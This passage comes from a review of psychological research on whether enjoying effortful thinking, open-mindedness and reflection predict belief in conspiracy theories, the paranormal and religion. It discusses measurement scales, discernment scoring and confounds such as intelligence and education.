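| Empathy | −.03 | −.02 | .13 | .31 |
| Happiness | −.13 | .10 | .11 | .27 |

Actively open-minded thinking was the best predictor of religious and conspiracy beliefs, and it predicted paranormal belief as well as trust in intuition did. The preference for effortful thinking was the best predictor of how happy and empathetic people said they were, but it correlated only weakly with their beliefs. Among people with similar scores on the other three dispositions, it no longer reliably predicted any of the four kinds of belief in the table. This is evidence against the idea that disliking thought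 makes people believe strange things.

Comparing only people who are equally open-minded isn't conclusive, though. People who enjoy thinking may become more open-minded over the years because they keep coming across good objections to their views. The comparison would then hide part of the effect of enjoying thinking.

Newton and colleagues also surveyed 1,090 Americans and 1,001 Canadians about COVID-19 in August 2020. Actively open-minded thinking was again the best predictor of mistaken beliefs, such as that the virus was a bioweapon from a Chinese laboratory. In the American sample, its correlation with these beliefs was −.58, compared with −.41 for the preference for effortful thinking and −.30 for the Cognitive Reflection Test. The test's lower reliability explains little of the gap, because correcting for unreliability in both measures only changes the correlations to about −.61 for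 open-minded thinking and −.36 for the test. People who preferred effortful thinking also had slightly fewer mistaken beliefs than people with similar scores on the other measures, so enjoying thought may have made some difference here.

None of the four dispositions predicted attitudes to vaccines nearly as well. Open-mindedness and trust in intuition did best overall, with correlations between .20 and .27 in size. Among American conservatives, only close-minded thinking reliably predicted these attitudes, and it did so weakly (−.14).

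### People who agree with everything

Agreeing with any statement in this questionnaire makes a person look less analytical, so people who agree with almost anything distort its results more than those of the 18-statement Need for Cognition Scale. Someone who gives the highest answer, 6, to all 24 statements scores 6 out of 6 for close-minded and intuitive thinking. Researchers reverse her answers for the other two dispositions, so she scores 1 out of 6 on those. If she also agrees with every conspiracy theory, her answers add to a false link between less analytical thinking and belief in conspiracy theories.

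The usual remedy is to balance the statements, so that agreement raises the score on half of them and lowers it on the other half. Ballová Mikušková, Kohút and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Styles (And How We Measure Them) Matter*, created a balanced version and tested the questionnaire outside the United States and Canada, in samples of 1,233 and 712 people. The four dispositions still fitted people's answers acceptably, and both the original and the balanced version predicted unfounded beliefs. Indiscriminate agreement therefore can't fully explain the link, but it could explain part of it, because balancing is an imperfect remedy. *Measuring single constructs by single items* notes that reversed statements often contain a "not", and that people who tend to agree may respond to these differently.

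*Multidimensional intuitive–analytic thinking style and its relation to moral concerns* found the same four dispositions in Türkiye, so they are not unique to North Americans. However, Ballová Mikušková and colleagues found conceptual and statistical problems with the statements about actively open-minded and close-minded thinking. Such problems could arise because open-minded people can have good reasons to agree with statements that lower their scores. One statement is that a belief isn't necessarily wrong just because some evidence conflicts with it. This is true, since the evidence might come from a faulty instrument, but agreeing with it lowers a person's score for open-mindedness. Likewise, a mathematician might agree that "The truth does not change" and still be quick to admit a mistake.

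### Good at puzzles but not open-minded

Correlations describe how measures go together on average and can hide unusual combinations of scores. In *Types of Analytic Thinkers*, Svedholm-Häkkinen (2025) looked for such combinations in three samples of 339, 400 and 2,484 people. She used latent profile analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of scores, on measures of need for cognition, actively open-minded thinking and cognitive reflection.

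She found two types of non-analytic thinkers and three types of highly analytic ones. Of the analytic types, "Overall Analytic" thinkers scored high on every measure. "Open" thinkers enjoyed thinking and were open-minded but did not do especially well on the reflection problems. "Reflective" thinkers scored high on the problems but not on the two questionnaires.

The Overall Analytic and Open thinkers resisted misinformation and conspiracy thinking about as much as one would expect of analytic people. The Reflective thinkers did not, even though they were good at catching tempting wrong answers. Perhaps they catch such answers only when they know they are taking a test. Or they may be good with numbers but no more inclined than other people to question what they read.

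The finding about Open thinkers is harder to reconcile with Ståhl and van Prooijen's first study, where people who valued rationality but did badly on similar problems had the strongest general tendency to suspect conspiracies. This is possibly because people can value evidence without being willing to change their minds. A committed conspiracy theorist may care about evidence and collect a lot of it, yet never consider that he might be wrong. The earlier result may also have been a fluke, since Ståhl and van Prooijen did not measure this tendency in their second study, and a similar result for belief in conspiracy theories did not replicate there.

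Open thinkers scored high on both questionnaires, so their results can't show whether enjoying thought or being open-minded protected them. The correlations Newton and colleagues found suggest it was mostly open-mindedness.

Svedholm-Häkkinen also argues that researchers who average the three measures into one score should stop. Suppose a Reflective thinker scores 1.5 standard deviations above average on the problems and 0.5 below average on each questionnaire, while an Open thinker scores 0.5 below average on the problems and 0.5 above average on each questionnaire. Both would get the same combined score, about 0.17, although they might respond very differently to a false news story.

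### Choosing a measure

A person may check her answers and be willing to change her mind but still not know what good evidence looks like. In *Looking for Truth*, Teličák, Čavojová and colleagues (2026) studied this skill by measuring scientific reasoning in 409 Slovak adults, including the ability to judge whether a claim is testable. Participants with better scientific reasoning believed less in both medical and political conspiracy theories, while analytic thinking predicted disbelief only in the political ones. Researchers studying why people hold unsupported beliefs would benefit from measuring this skill as well as people's dispositions.

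| Question | Measure to use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Does she enjoy thinking? | Need for Cognition Scale | Whether she checks her answers or weighs evidence fairly |
| Does she stop to check a first answer? | Cognitive Reflection Test, with reworded problems and some that need no arithmetic | Whether a wrong answer comes from not checking or from lack of skill |
| Would she change her mind if the evidence called for it? | A scale of actively open-minded thinking | Bias that she doesn't notice in herself |
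| Does she trust her gut, whether or not she likes analysis? | Rational-Experiential Inventory | Whether her hunches are any good |
| Does she think that beliefs ought to rest on evidence? | A scale of valuing rationality | Whether she has the skill to act on this |
| Is she curious about herself, or does she brood? | Rumination–Reflection Questionnaire | How she thinks about anything else |
| Which disposition goes with a particular belief? | The balanced version of Newton and colleagues' questionnaire | Finer differences within each disposition, and traits unrelated to the reflection problems |
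| Can she tell good evidence from bad? | A test of scientific reasoning | Whether she uses the skill on beliefs that she would hate to lose |

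## Measuring belief in unsupported claims

To test whether any of these traits go with unsupported beliefs, researchers first have to decide which beliefs count as unsupported. They usually choose claims that conflict with established knowledge. Dean, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *Development of the Paranormal and Supernatural Beliefs Scale*, follow the common practice of calling something paranormal if it would break the basic principles of current science, as telepathy, astrology and hauntings would. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, apply a similar test to a wider class of "epistemically suspect" beliefs. Belief in angels is one of their examples, because angels supposedly move through walls and everyone knows that solid objects can't.

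Conspiracy theories are harder to sort, because a plot need not violate any law of nature. Imhoff and Bertlich (2024), in *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?*, recall that American activists in the 1960s rightly suspected the government of infiltrating and undermining their movements. The public learned of this after a group of citizens stole files from an FBI office and shared them with the press. Before then, an activist who was certain of the plot may have held a true but unsupported belief. Researchers can rarely establish for themselves whether an alleged plot is real, so they tend to pick theories that look implausible.

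### Ghosts, monsters and God

The most widely used questionnaire about the paranormal is the Revised Paranormal Belief Scale. People rate their agreement with 26 statements, such as "If you break a mirror you will have bad luck," on a seven-point scale. The statements cover seven themes, including witchcraft, superstition and seeing the future.

Not all the statements belong together. One is that the Loch Ness monster exists, but a large unknown animal in a Scottish lake would not violate any scientific principle. Some researchers also argue that people who believe in such creatures are not especially likely to believe in telepathy. Only one of the 26 statements is reversed, so someone who agrees with everything will look like a firm believer. To try to improve on this, Dean and colleagues tested 29 statements, six of them reversed, on 231 adults. The 13 they kept work best for distinguishing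 moderate believers from strong ones.

The Revised Paranormal Belief Scale also includes the statement "I believe in God", which *Mind over matter?* gives as an example of the scale's religious theme. Philosophers still argue about whether the evidence supports this belief, while hardly any argue about whether breaking a mirror brings bad luck. Many believers would add that their faith isn't meant to rest on such evidence. A researcher who counts belief in God as unsupported is therefore taking a side in this dispute.

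Religious belief should also be scored separately because it may not rise and fall with paranormal belief. Some studies suggest that paranormal belief rises with religious belief up to a point and then falls among the very devout, perhaps because many religions condemn fortune-telling. A devout person who rejects astrology and an atheist who believes in it could therefore get similar totals. In Newton and colleagues' data, close-minded thinking was associated with religious belief but not with paranormal belief, a difference that a combined score would hide. Pennycook and colleagues left the religious statements out of the scale in one study and kept them in another. *Magic Performances* takes a better approach by scoring the four religious statements separately from the other 22, on the grounds that culture may influence them more.

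### Secret plots

Early questionnaires about conspiracy theories asked about famous cases, such as the moon landing and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Such theories go out of fashion, and many, such as those about the London bombings of July 2005, are unfamiliar abroad. For *Measuring Belief in Conspiracy Theories*, Brotherton, French and Pickering (2013) therefore wrote 75 statements that named no particular event and gave them to 489 volunteers. They identified five themes in the answers, including secret control of the world and crimes by governments, and chose 15 statements covering these themes to form the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs scale. Respondents rate statements such as "Evidence of alien contact is being concealed from the public" from "definitely not true" to "definitely true".

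The Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire is even vaguer. Bruder, Haffke and colleagues (2013) used it in *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures* to measure a general tendency to see plots behind events, which they call conspiracy mentality. People rate how likely five statements are to be true, from 0 (certainly not) to 10 (certain). One is that "politicians usually do not tell us the true motives for their decisions". The average answer on the English version was 8.12, so agreeing with this statement hardly distinguishes a person from others. However, the volunteers may have been unusually interested in the subject, since the link to the study spread through online groups and forums.

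They were much more doubtful that government agencies closely monitor all citizens, which they rated at 3.90. The questionnaire came out in April 2013. In June, Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was secretly collecting electronic communications on a huge scale. "All citizens" may still be an exaggeration, but the revelations made the belief much easier to defend. Agreeing with it still raised a person's score by the same amount.

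It is also unclear what people mean when they agree with a conspiracy theory. People who think that Princess Diana faked her own death are more likely than others to think that she was murdered. Nobody can sensibly be convinced of both, but someone who distrusts the official story can reasonably consider both possible. In *Convictions or Plausibility Judgements?*, Nera and Sutton (2025) asked 582 Americans, half of them recruited from people who had rejected the COVID-19 vaccine, about ten theories. Of those who completely agreed or completely disagreed with a theory, 76.9% thought that the available evidence definitely proved them right. Extreme answers therefore usually express a conviction, though nearly a quarter of these people may have meant something weaker.

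### Profound-sounding nonsense

Pennycook and colleagues used meaningless sentences, so they did not have to establish whether any claim was true. They took ten from websites that string buzzwords together at random, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", and asked 280 Canadian students how profound each one was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). The average rating was 2.6, and more than a quarter of the students gave the ten sentences an average above 3.

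A meaningless sentence makes no claim about the world, so calling it profound is not quite an unsupported belief. The instructions also asked the students to take a moment to think about what each sentence might mean, so a student who made up a meaning and liked it may simply have been cooperating. Still, people who rated the sentences as more profound also tended to believe more in the paranormal in the two later samples where Pennycook and colleagues measured this (correlations of .35 and .30).

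### If every statement is implausible

Imhoff and Bertlich object to how psychologists usually measure belief in conspiracy theories. If every theory on a scale is implausible, someone may get a high score because she suspects powerful people of plotting or because she tends to agree with implausible statements of any kind. The well-known finding that people who reflect less believe more in conspiracy theories would then be close to trivial, since it would only mean that weaker reasoners are more likely to accept things that are probably wrong.

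Some evidence supports the second explanation. Bensley (2021) found that people who believed false and invented conspiracy theories were also more likely to accept paranormal claims, pseudoscience and popular misconceptions about psychology. In Imhoff and Bertlich's research, people with higher scores on the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs scale gave less support to democratic principles. But in a follow-up study, this link collapsed once the researchers controlled for belief in implausible statements unrelated to conspiracies, so suspicion may not explain it.

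*Just Because It's a Conspiracy Theory* (Frenken, Reusch and Imhoff, 2024) used theories that varied in plausibility to separate suspicion from poor judgment. According to Dolan's *The divergent psychology of plausible versus implausible conspiracy theories* (2024), the researchers had 122 German students rate 11 invented theories, then kept the three that seemed most plausible and three that seemed implausible. In one plausible theory, a group of rich people manipulates the stock market through insider trading and false rumours. In an implausible one, the government of a made-up country stages a terrorist attack on a train station to win back support before an election.

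In the first study, 271 people in Britain and the United States rated these six theories. Those who did worse on the Cognitive Reflection Test found the implausible theories more believable, as did those who were more impressed by nonsense, trusted their intuition more or described themselves as less analytical. None of these measures reliably predicted belief in the plausible theories. A self-report questionnaire about critical thinking habits did not predict belief in either kind. *Of tinfoil hats and thinking caps* (Hattersley, Brown and colleagues, 2022) had also found that reasoning was more closely related to belief in implausible conspiracy theories than in plausible ones.

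The theories in Frenken and colleagues' first study differed in other ways too. Stock market fraud is more familiar than a staged massacre and doesn't involve deaths. To deal with this, the second study, with 292 people, kept the theory the same and changed the evidence. Participants read about an invented event and several possible explanations, one of which was a conspiracy. They rated the explanations at the start, again after receiving more information, and a third time after a last piece of evidence. The evidence sometimes supported the conspiracy and sometimes another explanation.

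People who were less analytical or more impressed by nonsense still tended to believe in the conspiracy more than others did when the evidence went against it, but these traits made no detectable difference when the evidence supported it. This result is more convincing than the first because the conspiracy theory's subject can't explain it. However, samples of this size could easily miss a correlation of about .10, so a weak link between reflection and belief in plausible conspiracies remains possible.

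Imhoff and his colleagues had hoped that vague statements about conspiracy mentality would avoid the problem, but these helped only partly. People with a strong conspiracy mentality believed more in both kinds of theory, especially the implausible ones. They also did worse on the reflection problems, though this link was weaker than the one for implausible theories. Imhoff and Bertlich suggest that the weaker link might vanish or reverse in very corrupt countries, where people have good reason to be suspicious. In Bruder and colleagues' study, agreement with the statement that seemingly unconnected events are often the result of secret activities averaged 6.97 on the Turkish version and 4.69 on the English version. The scores don't show whether the Turkish speakers were more credulous or knew of more secret dealings.

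One can reply that implausible theories are the ones that do harm. Brotherton and colleagues cite research linking conspiracy beliefs about HIV to poorer adherence to treatment, and linking fears of a plot behind childhood vaccines to falling vaccination rates. Karlsson and colleagues mention a study in which people who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19 were more likely to try remedies such as swallowing colloidal silver. Imhoff and Bertlich accept the point and consider the usual scales suitable for research on such problems.

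These scales are also suited to testing the claim that people who dislike thinking hold more unsupported beliefs, since that claim isn't about suspicion in particular. But a high score could come from judging evidence badly or from believing claims too readily, and a researcher who asks only about implausible theories can't tell which.

### Believing everything and judging badly

Suppose Ines and Oskar each read ten true claims and ten false ones and say which they believe. Ines believes nine of the true claims and one of the false ones. Oskar believes all twenty. If the researcher had used only the false claims, Ines would score 1 and Oskar 10, and Oskar would seem a terrible judge of evidence. Two more people show the flaw in this measure. Tomas tosses a coin for each claim and happens to believe five of each kind, while Ruth refuses to believe anything.

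| | False claims believed | True claims believed | Discernment (true minus false) | Readiness to believe (total out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Oskar | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Tomas | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Ruth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the false claims alone, Oskar looks twice as bad a judge as Tomas, and Ruth looks slightly better than Ines. Yet Oskar, Tomas and Ruth all fail to tell true from false, and they differ only in how readily they believe. Ines and Tomas believe the same number of claims, but Ines picks the right ones. The last two columns are both necessary because, as *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (2026) explains, subtracting belief in false claims from belief in true ones measures discernment but not a general tendency to say yes. Scoring the two separately also keeps people who agree with every statement on a questionnaire from being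 mistaken for especially bad judges, since they get the same scores as Oskar.

Simple subtraction is a little unfair to cautious people, so many researchers use a formula from signal detection theory, which was developed for problems such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen. The theory assumes that true claims seem more convincing than false ones on average, that both vary along a bell curve, and that a person believes whatever seems convincing enough to pass her threshold. Discernment, written d′, is the distance between the two curves:

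d′ = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For Ines, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28, so d′ is 2.56. Someone equally good at telling true claims from false ones, but with a threshold one standard deviation higher, would believe about 61% of true claims and 1% of false ones. Subtracting the second share from the first would give 60 percentage points for that person and 80 for Ines, although both have the same d′.

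Pennycook and colleagues tested whether good reasoners can tell nonsense from meaningful sentences or just rate everything as less profound. They asked people to rate the profundity of nonsense sentences and real quotations, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and subtracted each person's average rating of the nonsense from their average rating of the quotations. Among 114 Americans, better reasoners gave lower ratings to the nonsense (−.33) but not reliably to the quotations (−.12), and the difference score correlated with reasoning at .23. In a larger sample of 232, better reasoners gave lower ratings to both (−.21 and −.14), and the difference score's correlation with reasoning fell to .10, which was not reliably different from zero. Better reasoners' resistance to nonsense may therefore partly be a general reluctance to call things profound.

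For factual claims, the evidence that reflective people have better judgment is stronger. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2026) studied true and false claims about politics and about COVID-19 vaccines in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* People who scored higher on cognitive reflection and actively open-minded thinking were better at telling true from false in both studies, but these traits did not reliably predict how readily people believed claims in general. *Blinded by the Lies or Lifting the Blinds?* tested belief in eight plausible and eight implausible conspiracy theories in Germany and Britain. Open-minded people were again better at telling the plausible theories from the implausible ones, while people with a strong conspiracy mentality were more inclined to believe both kinds.

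*To Believe or Not to Believe in Conspiracy Claims?* reports that people low in conspiracy mentality were better at distinguishing warranted claims from unwarranted ones. However, they also underestimated how common conspiracies are.

The same distinction may help explain why Frenken and colleagues found that reflective people believed implausible conspiracies less than other people did, but did not find that they believed plausible ones more. If reflective people were only more discerning, both differences should have appeared. Perhaps they are also slightly more reluctant to believe in any conspiracy, which would cancel out any greater belief in the plausible ones.

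Even a balanced set of true and false claims can give misleading results if people welcome some of the claims more than others. If all ten true claims favoured Ines's political party and all ten false ones favoured its opponents, she could score 8 through loyalty to her party. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) therefore separately measure myside bias, the tendency to accept claims more readily when they fit one's existing views. To do this, researchers need some claims that fit a person's views and some that don't, among both the true claims and the false ones. As in the research that Kunda reviewed, prior beliefs could produce this bias even in people with no wish to believe the claims.

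## Estimating how far dislike of thinking and unsupported belief go together

Researchers can test whether people who like thinking less hold more unsupported beliefs by measuring how the same people think and what they believe. They have done this most often for conspiracy theories.

Yelbuz, Madan and Alper (2022), in *Reflective thinking predicts lower conspiracy beliefs*, combined such studies in a meta-analysis, which averages many results and gives more weight to the more precise ones. They searched the literature in early 2022, asked other researchers for unpublished data, and collected 181 correlations from 145 samples. More reflective people tended to believe less in conspiracy theories, with an average correlation of −.189. About 94% of the correlations were negative.

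In the meta-analysis, "reflective thinking" covers both performance on tests and answers to questionnaires. The tests are mainly versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, and the questionnaires are most often versions of the Rational-Experiential Inventory, whose analytical half is close to the Need for Cognition Scale. Yelbuz and colleagues also separated belief in conspiracies generally from belief in particular theories, such as those about vaccines. The table gives the average correlations, with the number of results for each in brackets.

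| | Conspiracies in general | Particular theories |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires about thinking | −.173 (28) | −.146 (23) |
| Performance tests | −.175 (33) | −.219 (94) |

Yelbuz and colleagues describe these four averages as similar, which is roughly right. But for particular theories, the plausible range for questionnaires (−.196 to −.097) doesn't overlap with the range for performance tests (−.236 to −.201). Test scores therefore probably predict disbelief a little better than people's reports of how much they like to think. For need for cognition, the best guess from this meta-analysis is nearer −.16 than −.19.

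Averages like these can overstate a link if researchers publish only the studies that find one. Small studies would then show the strongest links, because a small study needs a strong link to reach statistical significance. Here the small studies tended to show weaker links, and published and unpublished results did not reliably differ. When a study reported several correlations of the same type, Yelbuz and colleagues used the weakest one in their main analysis, so their average may slightly understate the link.

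### What a correlation of −.19 amounts to

Squaring −.189 gives .036, so reflection and conspiracy belief have less than 4% of their variation in common. Suppose that both sets of scores follow bell curves and we pick two people at random. The chance that the more reflective person is also the less conspiratorial one is

1/2 + arcsin(0.189)/π ≈ 0.56

with the arcsine in radians. That is 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Or suppose that a fifth of the population firmly believes in conspiracy theories. About 24% of the less reflective half would be believers, and about 16% of the more reflective half. Most people in both halves would not be.

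Yelbuz and colleagues call the link close to medium-sized because psychologists often treat .20 as a medium correlation. That label is only relative to other findings in psychology, where most correlations are modest. Most conspiracy scales list implausible theories, so the link may have more to do with judging evidence badly than with being suspicious.

The true link is probably somewhat stronger than −.19, because random error in both measures weakens the correlation between them. To correct for this, researchers divide the correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together. If the reliabilities were .8 and .7, the corrected figure would be

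−.189 / √(.8 × .7) ≈ −.25

These are realistic values for short measures. *The usual suspects*, a study of belief in conspiracy theories, used only five need for cognition statements, with a reliability of .72. But even a correlation of −.25 means that the two traits share only about 6% of their variation. If two people were picked at random, the more reflective one would be less inclined to believe conspiracy theories 58% of the time.

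A link this weak is easy to miss. Yelbuz and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 290 participants to have a 90% chance of detecting it. With 100 participants, the chance is only about 50%, so it is not surprising that some studies find no link. Yelbuz and colleagues mention one study, with a comparatively small sample, that found no reliable link between general conspiracy belief and either half of the Rational-Experiential Inventory.

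### Ghosts, God and evolution

The links with other unsupported beliefs are of similar size. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020), in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, surveyed 1,692 Americans in three studies. They measured open-mindedness with eight statements about whether people should change their views when the evidence goes against them, and added reflection problems in the second and third studies. The table shows the correlations from the third study (778 participants). Accepting science meant, for example, agreeing that evolution best explains human origins and disagreeing that vaccines can cause autism.

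| | Reflection problems, everyone | Open-mindedness, everyone | Open-mindedness, Democrats | Open-mindedness, Independents | Open-mindedness, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy belief | −.15 | −.19 | −.32 | −.06 | −.12 |
| Paranormal belief | −.21 | −.22 | −.33 | −.15 | −.14 |
| Religious belief | −.17 | −.20 | −.27 | −.16 | −.07 |
| Accepting science | .18 | .35 | .46 | .32 | .19 |

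Open-mindedness predicted acceptance of science clearly better than the reflection problems did, but it was hardly better at predicting paranormal belief. It predicted every kind of belief most strongly among Democrats. Among Republicans, its link with conspiracy belief was too weak to distinguish from zero, and the correlation between conspiracy belief and the reflection problems was only −.03. Pennycook and colleagues doubt that more uniform answers among Republicans explain this, since scores varied about as much in both parties. A national average can therefore misrepresent particular groups within the country.

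The correlations also depend on where participants were recruited. In the first study, which used Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, the correlations with open-mindedness were much stronger, at −.36 for conspiracy belief, −.40 for paranormal belief and .65 for accepting science. Stanovich and Toplak report a similar difference for superstitious thinking, with a correlation of −.59 in a Mechanical Turk sample and −.44 among university students. Reading only the Mechanical Turk studies would make open-mindedness seem far more important than it appears to be in the general population.

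How strongly open-mindedness correlates with religious belief depends heavily on one word in the statements used to measure it. In the second study, Pennycook and colleagues randomly gave some participants statements about changing one's "beliefs" and others nearly the same statements about changing one's "opinions". The correlation was −.42 in the first group and −.20 in the second, which supports Stanovich and Toplak's warning that religious people may take "beliefs" to mean their faith. The links with conspiracy and paranormal belief were no weaker when the statements used the word "opinions", so the wording seems to matter mainly for research on religion.

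The link with religion may also vary between countries. In a 2018 study of 3,461 people in 13 countries, the psychologist Will Gervais and his colleagues found that more reflective people were less religious in the sample as a whole, but the evidence was clear in only three countries. The link could still exist in the other ten, because a sample of about 270 people, the average per country, would usually be too small to detect a true correlation of −.10. In a later study of 19 countries, Omid Ghasemi and his colleagues again found that more reflective people were more likely to disbelieve in God. A weak link is probably widespread, but it may be especially hard to detect in countries where nearly everyone grows up religious and beliefs vary little.

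### Enjoying thought compared with being open to evidence

Most of these results concern solving problems or being open to evidence, but the popular claim is about people who dislike thinking. Fewer studies have measured need for cognition itself. *Populist attitudes and belief in conspiracy theories* (Mehl, Rief and colleagues, 2025) measured it in an online survey of 483 people. *Thinking Preferences and Conspiracy Belief* describes the same German questionnaire as having 14 need for cognition statements, adapted from Cacioppo and Petty's original 45. Among people of the same age, sex and education, those who enjoyed thinking more believed less in conspiracy theories (−.175). Trust in intuition was a much better predictor (.360).

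*Mind over matter?* reports a similar pattern for paranormal belief among 300 people recruited through social media. Belief correlated −.22 with the analytical half of the Rational-Experiential Inventory and .45 with the intuitive half. Confidence in science as a way of finding the truth correlated .20 with the analytical half and −.42 with the intuitive half. *Paranormal beliefs and cognitive function*, a review of four decades of older research, found 13 studies of thinking style, with about 4,100 participants. They consistently linked paranormal belief to intuitive thinking, but their results for analytical thinking were mixed.

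These correlations for need for cognition are about as strong as those for open-mindedness in Pennycook and colleagues' third study. But the participants, questionnaires and countries were different, so it is better to compare the two traits in the same people. When Newton and colleagues did this, the preference for effortful thinking predicted conspiracy and paranormal belief about half as well as open-mindedness did, or slightly worse. Most of their open-mindedness statements mention "beliefs", which probably exaggerates the link with religion. But the experiment with "opinions" suggests that this wording should have little effect on the links with conspiracy and paranormal belief, so need for cognition does seem to be the weaker predictor.

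The results of *Mind over matter?* also count against the idea that believers dislike thinking. The study divided participants into a group with more confidence in science (55%) and a group with more paranormal belief (45%). On the analytical scale, which runs from 20 to 100, the believers averaged 73.5 and the others 77.6, both well above the midpoint of 60. The gap was much larger on the intuitive scale, where the believers averaged 73.0 and the others 62.3. The typical believer in this sample apparently enjoys analysis and also trusts hunches. A 20-minute survey on science and the paranormal may have attracted people who like thinking, so believers in general may enjoy it less.

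Paranormal belief was also almost unrelated to need for closure (.08) and to dogmatism (−.03). The study measured dogmatism with statements such as "There is a single correct way to do most things". If people believed in telepathy and spirits because they wanted firm answers, need for closure should have predicted these beliefs better. People with more confidence in science tended to be slightly more dogmatic (.20).

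### Whether people care about being rational

A weak average link could reflect a strong link among some people and none among others. Mehl and colleagues found that enjoyment of thinking was linked to disbelief in conspiracy theories mainly among people who were less hostile to elites. Someone who is sure that officials lie might enjoy trying to work out what those officials are hiding. However, the difference was small, and the researchers had not predicted it.

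Valuing rationality is a better-tested condition for the link between reflection and scepticism. In the first study by Ståhl and van Prooijen, the link was stronger among people who valued rationality more. For each standard deviation increase in problem scores, belief in well-known conspiracy theories was 0.57 points lower on a seven-point scale among people who valued rationality strongly, and 0.11 points lower among those who valued it weakly. In their second study, the pattern held up for paranormal belief but not for conspiracy belief.

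Both studies asked only about unsupported claims, so people who solved the problems and valued rationality might simply have doubted everything. Yilmaz and Ståhl (2025), in *Pro‐Science Beliefs*, therefore also asked Americans about well-supported claims, in a first study with 470 participants and a second with 512. They had planned to group the statements by whether liberals or conservatives would be more likely to accept them, but the answers didn't fit these groups, so they created one scale for accepting science and another for scepticism about alternative medicine.

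In both studies, reflective people were more sceptical of alternative medicine, even if they cared relatively little about rationality. Among people who valued rationality strongly, each standard deviation increase in problem scores went with 0.40 points more scepticism on a six-point scale in the first study and 0.63 in the second. Among those who valued it weakly, the increases were 0.22 and 0.43 points.

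The first study linked reflection to accepting science only among people who strongly valued rationality (0.23 points, against 0.01). The second study did not find this difference. When Yilmaz and Ståhl pooled the two studies, the difference was barely distinguishable from zero and explained only 0.4% of the variation in people's answers. The pooled data include the first study, so they don't independently confirm its result. Valuing rationality probably makes ability more useful, but the difference may be small, and the evidence is best for paranormal belief and alternative medicine.

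Caring about rationality also went with accepting science, whether or not people did well on the reflection problems. It correlated with acceptance at about .34, compared with about .15 for the problems. In both studies, though, the problems better predicted scepticism about alternative medicine. Perhaps people need more skill to see what is wrong with a remedy than to accept what scientists have already established.

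The results for science also differed by political leaning. In the pooled data, liberals who did better on the problems accepted more of the science, while conservatives who did better accepted slightly less of it. Yilmaz and Ståhl think that either wishes or different prior beliefs could explain this, and correlations can't show which. They found no such difference for alternative medicine, which is less political.

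### Is it just intelligence?

People who solve reflection problems tend to be intelligent, which may make it easier for them to see the flaws in a bad claim. *Critical Thinking, Intelligence, and Unsubstantiated Beliefs*, a review, notes that few studies of critical thinking and unsupported beliefs have also measured intelligence. Ståhl and van Prooijen's second study did measure it, and cognitive ability explained the results better than reflection did. Scores on its short tests of numeracy and vocabulary correlated at .58 with scores on the reflection problems.

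A formula shows how much ability could explain. It estimates the correlation between thinking and belief among people of equal ability:

adjusted r = (a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

Here a is the ordinary correlation between thinking and belief, b the correlation between thinking and ability, and c the correlation between ability and belief. This example uses −.19 for a and assumes that c is −.25. For the reflection problems, b is .58, so the adjusted correlation is only −.06. For need for cognition, b was no higher than .18 in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, and using .18 gives an adjusted correlation of −.15.

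So intelligence might explain most of the link between the reflection problems and conspiracy belief, but much less of the link between need for cognition and conspiracy belief. This makes the weak correlations for need for cognition more interesting than they look. However, the value of c is an assumption, and Shaw and Nave's two-minute reasoning test may have understated how closely need for cognition is related to ability.

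It is unclear whether intelligence is related to paranormal belief. *Paranormal beliefs and cognitive function* reports that studies of intelligence, critical thinking and academic performance found a link with paranormal belief about as often as they found none. The review suggests the results may depend on participants' ages and on whether a test measures accumulated knowledge or the ability to solve new problems.

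History also suggests that greater ability doesn't necessarily make people less credulous. Intelligence test scores rose considerably during the twentieth century, but Ståhl and van Prooijen cite a study of more than 100,000 letters published in the *New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* between 1890 and 2010 that found no trend in how often the writers alleged conspiracies. This is weak evidence about the public, because editors choose which letters to print.

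### Education, and beliefs that change how people think

Education does not seem to fully explain why people who enjoy thinking tend to hold fewer unsupported beliefs. Mehl and colleagues found a correlation of −.175 between enjoying thought and holding unsupported beliefs after adjusting for education, age and sex. *A Novel Measure of Intuitive-Analytic Thinking Styles* (Newton, Feeney and Pennycook, 2021) also reports that its results held after adjusting for education, age, gender and income.

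This makes it unlikely that the amount of schooling explains the link, but adjusting for education is crude. Of two people with the same level of degree, one may have studied physics and the other marketing, or they may have gone to very different schools. About 60% of Mehl's participants had a university degree, so the survey included relatively few people with little education. If schooling reduces unsupported beliefs by teaching people to think, adjusting for it also hides part of the effect of thinking.

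Beliefs may also affect how people think, or at least how they describe their thinking. Someone who becomes convinced she is psychic has a new reason to say that she trusts her hunches. This may partly explain why trust in intuition predicts paranormal belief so well. Someone who joins a group of conspiracy theorists may learn to see loyalty to one's beliefs as a virtue, which would lower her open-mindedness score.

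Such influences can't easily explain the results for the reflection problems, because believing in astrology doesn't change the correct answer to a question about the price of a ball. The performance tests in the meta-analysis also predicted conspiracy belief at least as well as the questionnaires did, so the link doesn't depend only on how believers describe themselves. A belief could still make people less inclined to check their answers, but a reluctance to check seems to lead more directly to the belief.

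*Cognitive styles and psi* found that 44 academics who study supposed psychic phenomena had thinking styles closer to those of sceptics than to those of ordinary believers. This is some evidence against the idea that taking such phenomena seriously makes people less open-minded. However, open-minded people may be more likely to become academics, and academic training may protect them from whatever effect the belief has on others.

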